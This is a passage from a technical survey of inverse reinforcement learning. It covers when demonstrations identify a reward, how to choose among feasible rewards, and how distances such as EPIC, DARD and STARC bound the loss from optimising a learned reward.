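apart from logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on S. The demonstrations only have to determine the expert's average features at each step, because its return under any candidate is a weighted sum of these averages. For d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 80,000 demonstrations and 320 million exploration episodes, whether there are a thousand states or 10³⁰¹⁰.

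For finite environments without features, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm needs substantially fewer exploration episodes than CATY-IRL. They prove no such lower bound for linear MDPs and do not test CATY-IRL in experiments.

### What the score gives up

CATY-IRL classifies candidate rewards but doesn't produce them. It also can't distinguish a feasible reward from one that is almost feasible. With a threshold of ε, it accepts every feasible reward with high probability, but it may also accept rewards with scores of up to 2ε.

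A low score, like a pass on the relaxed test of Kamoutsi and colleagues, shows only that the candidate explains the expert's behaviour. Someone who optimised candidate 3 would serve soup and get a true reward of −1 instead of 1. The feasible set has the same limitation, because the demonstrations don't show how cake compares with soup.

The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying candidate 2 by 0.005 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01, the same as candidate 1's, although the preferences it describes haven't changed. Any reward can be scaled down enough to pass any positive threshold, so scores are only comparable once we fix a scale. Dividing the score by the gap between the highest and lowest achievable returns would fix the scale, except for rewards under which all policies earn the same return.

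If the learner can't explore, even unlimited demonstrations may not determine the score. In an example from *Reward Compatibility*, the expert's first action always leads to a state with reward 0. Nobody has tried the other action, which might lead to the same state or to one with reward 1. The candidate's score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst scores that the data allow. Their method works only in finite environments, and the amount of data it needs grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the data cover. In a huge environment, that probability is usually tiny.

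### Choosing one reward from the set

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods return whichever feasible reward their optimiser reaches. In 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed two rules for choosing among feasible rewards in a more principled way, both for finite environments.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* chooses the answer whose worst loss over all feasible rewards is smallest. The size of that loss shows how uninformative the data are for the intended task. When the answer is itself a reward, it may lie outside the feasible set. (If the feasible set is convex and the loss is ordinary Euclidean distance, it always lies inside.)

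The other rule, from Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, averages all rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Returns are linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for the average reward has the lowest average loss. For example, with one state, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an expert that takes the first action, the average reward is 1/3 for the first action and −1/3 for the second.

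The choice of bounded region matters because, as Lazzati and Metelli show, giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies before any data arrive. Suppose an agent in state A can stay or move to B, where it remains for ever and has two actions to choose from. With γ = 0.9, moving is optimal for 65% of these rewards, because B offers two chances of a high reward. Lazzati and Metelli reshape the region so that every deterministic policy is equally likely, and derive a formula for the resulting average.

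This doesn't carry over directly to a continuum, because there is no uniform distribution over all bounded functions on an infinite set. One could average over the weights of a finite list of features, but the result would depend on which features are chosen and how they are scaled.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) selects the reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a worse baseline, such as a random policy. The gap is linear in the reward, so its maximum lies on the boundary of the set of allowed rewards unless the gap is constant across that set. The selected reward therefore depends on the limits the user places on rewards.

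### Uniqueness that comes from the features

A short list of features can also make the reward unique. If two bounded rewards fit the policy of an entropy-regularised agent with known λ in a discounted linear MDP, they differ by w(s) − γ(P_a w)(s) for some bounded w. In a linear MDP, P_a w is always a weighted sum of features, so the difference is a weighted sum of features exactly when w is.

Constants always pass this test, because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1 and so φ(s,a)·μ(S) = 1. The reward is therefore unique up to a constant exactly when no non-constant function of the state alone is a weighted sum of the features. We can check this from the feature list, without any data. Any finite MDP becomes linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. Every function of the state then passes the test, so the reward has |S| free values, as in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues.

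Uniqueness of this kind doesn't show that the reward is right. Suppose a load s between 0 and 1 arrives at random each day, whatever the agent did before, and the agent either helps (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0). With λ = 1, we observe that the log-odds of helping are exactly s, so the agent helps half the time when the load is 0 and 73% of the time when it is 1. Here are the rewards that fit, up to a constant, for three lists of features:

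| Features | Reward that fits | Load the agent would choose if it could |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and sa | sa | High |
| 1 and s(2 − a) | −s(2 − a) | Low |
| 1, s and sa | sa + ks, for any k | Depends on k |

Each of the two-feature lists gives a unique reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. The first treats a load as an opportunity to earn something by helping, while the second treats it as a burden that helping cuts in half. The two rewards differ by 2s, which doesn't affect behaviour as long as the agent can't influence the load. More data would not help us choose between them, and an observer who used only one list would see no sign of the other.

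The uniqueness in the investment example of Rolland and colleagues also came from a short list of features.

The features also reduce the amount of data an observer needs. The agent's policy is proportional to exp(w·φ(s,a)/λ), where w now stands for the d weights of its Q-function. All states share these weights, so observing the agent in one state gives information about its behavior in others. The agent can't behave differently in just one state, as the expert in the proof of Theorem 3.2 does, unless the features distinguish that state from the rest.

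Rolland and colleagues point out that their identifiability condition stays the same when another strongly convex, differentiable function of the policy replaces the entropy term. The argument about features also extends to agents that use such a function, provided every action keeps a positive probability. A quadratic penalty can reduce a poor action's probability to exactly zero, and the observer then learns only an upper limit on that action's Q-value relative to the others.

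### Neural-network rewards

None of the papers discussed here proves that a neural network's architecture lets demonstrations determine the reward. A flexible network that takes the state and action as inputs can closely approximate w − γP_a w for many different functions w, so restricting the reward to such networks does little by itself to reduce the ambiguity. Training still returns a single reward, but which one depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. Estimators such as GenPQR can use networks for their regressions, but the reward they recover is unique because of the normalisation.

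In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the compatibility score to other classes of rewards and environments, giving two conditions under which CATY-IRL works for them. It must be possible to estimate the highest achievable return for every reward in the class from a reasonable number of exploration episodes, and the expert's return from a reasonable number of demonstrations. The paper doesn't show that neural networks meet these conditions.

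For a single trained reward network, the expert's return is the easy part to estimate. With a horizon of H = 20 and rewards between −1 and 1, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate it to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, as long as the network wasn't trained on those demonstrations. This number doesn't depend on the state space or the size of the network.

The highest achievable return is harder to estimate, because reinforcement learning with a neural-network reward may not find the best policy. Any policy it finds gives a lower bound on that return, and hence on the score. If a policy earns a clearly higher return than the expert under the learned reward, the reward is incompatible with an optimal expert. If the search finds no such policy, the reward may be compatible, or the search may have missed a better policy.

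## Judging whether a learned reward is close enough

A learned reward is never exactly right, so anyone who plans to use one needs to know how far it is from the true reward. The size of the difference between the two is a poor measure of this. Potential shaping can make the difference as large as we like without changing how policies rank. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in finite environments, even a small ball around a reward, in any norm, contains shaped versions of it. Worse, two almost equal rewards can rank all policies in opposite orders, as 0.001r and −0.001r do.

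A useful distance between rewards ignores harmless changes, so it can be zero for two different rewards. If it is still symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, it is called a pseudometric. The three main proposals all map each reward to a standard representative, remove its scale, and compare the results.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces R by

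C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. The averages estimate the potentials at s and s' and cancel them. For example, the shaping rewards in the first section's table were 9 for moving from A to B, −10 for moving back, −1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. With both states equally likely, the average reward is 4.5 from A, −5.5 from B and −0.5 overall, so the step from A to B becomes

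9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.

The other three steps also become 0. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for a reward and its negative. These invariances also hold on continuous spaces if rewards and potentials are bounded.

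For finite environments, Gleave and colleagues bound the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does, the loss is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ the root-mean-square size of the true reward. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as |S|²|A|. For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ‖R‖D can therefore reach 6.4 million.

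Gleave and colleagues ran experiments in which a simulated point mass had to move around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward, Mirage, that equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy's data | EPIC distance, expert's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
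| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's data because the expert rarely goes near the spot, but a policy trained on Mirage does go there. The mixture of expert and random behaviour reveals the problem because it often gets round the wall and then strays from the goal.

### DARD

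EPIC's formula pairs states with next states drawn independently, so it needs rewards for transitions that can't happen. This is deliberate, since such transitions may become possible in a new environment. But a learned reward has seen no data there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's second step but uses a model of the dynamics in the first:

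C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

with S' drawn from the possible successors of s, and S'' from those of s'. The result is still invariant to shaping.

EPIC and DARD were both tested on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. One reward was learned by regression and another from comparisons, and policies trained on them earned true returns of 82.3 and 32.8 respectively. On data from random actions, EPIC put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression-based one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put it further away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but a difference of 0.014 is little indication of such a large drop in return.

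Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works badly when nearby transitions have nearly equal rewards, as with smooth rewards and short time steps. The formula shows why. If the reward depends only on the current state, it reduces to

γ(R(s') − E[R(S')]),

which compares the state the agent reached with the others it could have reached one step from s. When those are almost equally good, most of what remains is noise in the learned reward.

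The same formula shows that DARD can miss differences that appear later. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left to L or right to M. L leads only to L₂ and M only to M₂, and the agent then stays there. One reward is 1 at L and 0 elsewhere. The other is the same except that it gives −1 at each step in L₂. Each state after the fork has only one successor, so the penalty at L₂ cancels out of every possible transition, and the DARD distance on those transitions is zero. With γ = 0.9, going left returns 0.9 under the first reward and −7.2 under the second, while going right returns 0 under both. Therefore, if the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions, DARD has no general regret bound, even for finite environments.

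### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the dynamics, but their representative always ranks policies the same way as the original reward. They call their family of distances Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). The simplest way to compute the representative is to fix any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and take

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') + γV_π(S')] − V_π(s),

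where S' is the next state. The right-hand side is Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s), the advantage of action a over following π. It removes both shaping and S'-redistribution. EPIC removes only shaping, so it can call two rewards different because they divide the same expected reward differently among next states.

A STARC distance then divides each reward's c(R) by its size in some norm and measures how far apart the two results are. In a finite environment, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as high can still lower the true return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that the largest such loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns, lies between Ld and Ud, where d is the distance and L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance is therefore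 necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

EPIC lacks this guarantee because its bound contains the size of the whole reward, much of which may have no effect on policies' expected returns. Suppose a jump lands in A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1,000 for landing in A and −1,000 for landing in B doesn't change any policy's expected return. If we add this reward to both 0.001r and −0.001r, the EPIC distance between the two sums is tiny, but they still rank policies in opposite orders.

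In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm. Changing the norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

The one continuous test used a robot arm with an 11-dimensional state and a 2-dimensional action. The estimated distances ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but their values were far off. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the negative of the true reward at 1.71 instead of 2. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that noise makes the estimates too large, but the second estimate is too small. Independent errors in the two estimated representatives would explain both, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards √2, about 1.41. The distances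 imply correlations of 0.60 instead of 1, and −0.46 instead of −1.

### When a small average error is enough

If two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, every policy's expected return differs by at most ε/(1 − γ), on any state space. But test data usually give only an average error. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by 1 in a region that holds 0.0001 of the data, and right everywhere else. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but at γ = 0.9 the value of a policy that starts in the region and stays there is wrong by 10, as much as if the reward were wrong by 1 everywhere.

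How much an average error can hide depends on how far the policy moves from the data. Let K now be the largest factor by which the policy's occupancy measure, taken over transitions, exceeds the data distribution on any set. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error along the policy's path is at most √K times the root-mean-square error on the data, so

error in return ≤ √K × RMS error/(1 − γ).

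In the example, K is at least 10,000 and the RMS error is 0.01. If the policy spends its time within the region in the same proportions as the data, K is exactly 10,000 and the bound is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10, which equals the actual error. The same step improves the theorem of Gleave and colleagues by replacing K with √K.

Their proof also assumes that the coverage distribution draws states and next states independently. In a deterministic continuous environment, the transitions that can happen then have probability zero, so there is no finite K. We can avoid this by using real transitions and the standard deviation σ of the true reward's representative on them. The loss of true return is then at most

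4√K σD/(1 − γ),

where D is √((1 − ρ)/2) for the two representatives. This holds for bounded rewards on any space, both for EPIC and for STARC's advantage formula, because their representatives preserve the ranking of policies. At γ = 0.9 and D = 0.01, the bound is 0.8σ when K = 4 and 40σ when K = 10,000.

K can easily be huge or infinite. If the data cover 11 state variables uniformly and a policy keeps each variable within half of its range, K is at least 2,048. When actions are continuous, an optimal policy usually takes a single action in each state, and a randomised policy used to collect data has zero probability of taking exactly that action. No finite K is therefore large enough if the reward depends on the action.

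For continuous spaces, Gleave and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that rewards are smooth, meaning that they change at a rate of at most L. They replace K with a term that measures how far probability must move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution. The paper defines L as the rate for the original rewards, but it must be the rate for the standardised rewards. Otherwise, multiplying both rewards by 0.001 would shrink the new term by a factor of a million but the loss by only a factor of a thousand.

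They also prove that the loss tends to zero with the EPIC distance, provided the coverage distribution has a density with a positive lower bound and, again, the standardised rewards have a common L. The convergence can be very slow. An error that peaks at h and changes at a rate of at most L is at least h/2 within a distance h/(2L) of the peak. In n dimensions, the average error under uniform data is therefore at least a constant times hⁿ⁺¹/Lⁿ. To halve the largest error this allows, the average must fall by a factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 16,384 for the robot arm, with its 13 state and action dimensions combined.

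### Does STARC's guarantee need finitely many states?

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues assume finite spaces, and their proofs rely on this assumption. On a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other. The upper bound uses this fact to go from the chosen norm to the largest error, and again to go from the size of c(R) to the range of achievable returns. The lower bound also needs a matrix whose smallest singular value is positive, and this condition can fail on an infinite space in the same way as the stable recovery of rewards did.

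Even when the constants exist, they can grow with the number of states. Suppose the agent starts in one of 1,000,001 equally likely states and never leaves it. In one state the two actions give rewards of 1 and −1, and in each of the other million, the minor states, they give 0.000001 and −0.000001. A second reward function swaps the two values in every minor state. Together the minor states affect the expected return as much as the remaining state does, so optimising the second reward loses half of the achievable range. But the STARC distance with the usual Euclidean norm is only 0.002, because squaring such small rewards makes their contribution to the norm tiny. With N minor states that give rewards of ±1/N, the distance is about 2/√N and the loss is still half, so U must be at least about √N/4.

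On a continuum of states, no constant multiple of the distance bounds the loss. We can replace the major state with a short interval and spread an equal total reward thinly over the rest. As the interval shrinks, the distance tends to zero, but the loss stays at half the range.

The guarantee does survive for one choice of norm. Divide each reward's expected return by its own range over all policies, and call the results J₁ for the true reward and J₂ for the learned one. Define d as the range of J₁ − J₂ over all policies. Shaping and S'-redistribution change returns by at most a constant, so d ignores them automatically. If the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

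J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ (J₁ − J₂)(π₁) − (J₁ − J₂)(π₂) ≤ d.

The loss is thus at most d times the true reward's range, and U = 1.

For the lower bound, let ℓ be the worst-case loss as a fraction of the range, and shift both returns so that they run from 0 to 1. The best policy under J₂ must have J₁ of at least 1 − ℓ, and the worst policy under J₂ must have J₁ of at most ℓ. Mixtures of these two policies reach every value t of J₂, and at each one J₁ is within ℓ of t. Any other policy with J₂ = t ties with such a mixture under the learned reward, so their values of J₁ differ by at most ℓ. Hence J₁ and J₂ differ by at most 2ℓ for every policy, and d ≤ 4ℓ. (If no policy is exactly best or worst, the argument works with policies that come close.)

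The worst-case loss therefore lies between d/4 and d times the range. The proof uses only the convexity of the set of occupancy measures, so it holds for bounded measurable rewards on any space. In finite environments, this distance belongs to the STARC family because Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the range is a norm on the representatives. In the example with a million minor states, the distance equals 1.

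The drawback is that computing d takes six optimisations, to find the highest and lowest values of J₁, J₂ and J₁ − J₂, whereas EPIC was designed to avoid training policies at all. Reinforcement learning may also miss these extremes, in which case the estimate of d carries no guarantee. The two runs on J₁ − J₂ are still a useful test on their own, because they train policies to seek out behaviour on which the two rewards disagree. They could find Mirage's distant spot without anyone having to guess where it is.

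### Choosing a distance for a planned use

The right check depends on what will change between testing and use.

| Planned use | What to measure | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics, policies close to the data | STARC with an average error, and K | Real transitions from the data |
| Same dynamics, unrestricted optimisation | The range distance d | Policies trained to make the rewards disagree |
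| Known new dynamics or discount factor | STARC or d, recomputed for the new setting | Transitions simulated there |
| Unknown new dynamics | Largest error left after the best shaping and rescaling | Every transition that might become possible |

In the last case, suppose the learned reward is within ε, on every transition, of a positive constant *a* times the true reward plus a shaping term with a bounded potential. Optimising the learned reward then loses at most 2ε/(*a*(1 − γ)) of true return under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. EPIC checks for this kind of match on average instead of on every transition. It can serve as a screening test, but only if the learned reward was trained on data that covers the transitions in question.

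Language-model training often belongs in the first row. As shown in the section on comparisons, the penalty for departing from the reference model keeps K below exp(R/β), where R is the spread of learned rewards for a prompt. If the test answers come from the reference model and R = 1, then √K is at most about 1.6 for β = 1 and about 150 for β = 0.1. With a weaker penalty, the learned reward therefore needs a lower test error to be close enough.

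Before trusting an estimated distance, one can estimate the distance between the true reward and a randomly shaped copy of it. This distance should be zero, so any other result is estimation error. In the robot-arm test, the error was 0.90. A data set may also contain too few of the possible transitions to estimate the averages well. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies this problem.

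All these distances need a true reward to compare with, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since agreement between methods is some evidence that a reward is right. People can also rank behaviours, to check whether the learned reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure based on such rankings. Shaping can reverse the ranking of behaviours that start in different states, so the behaviours compared should all start in the same way.
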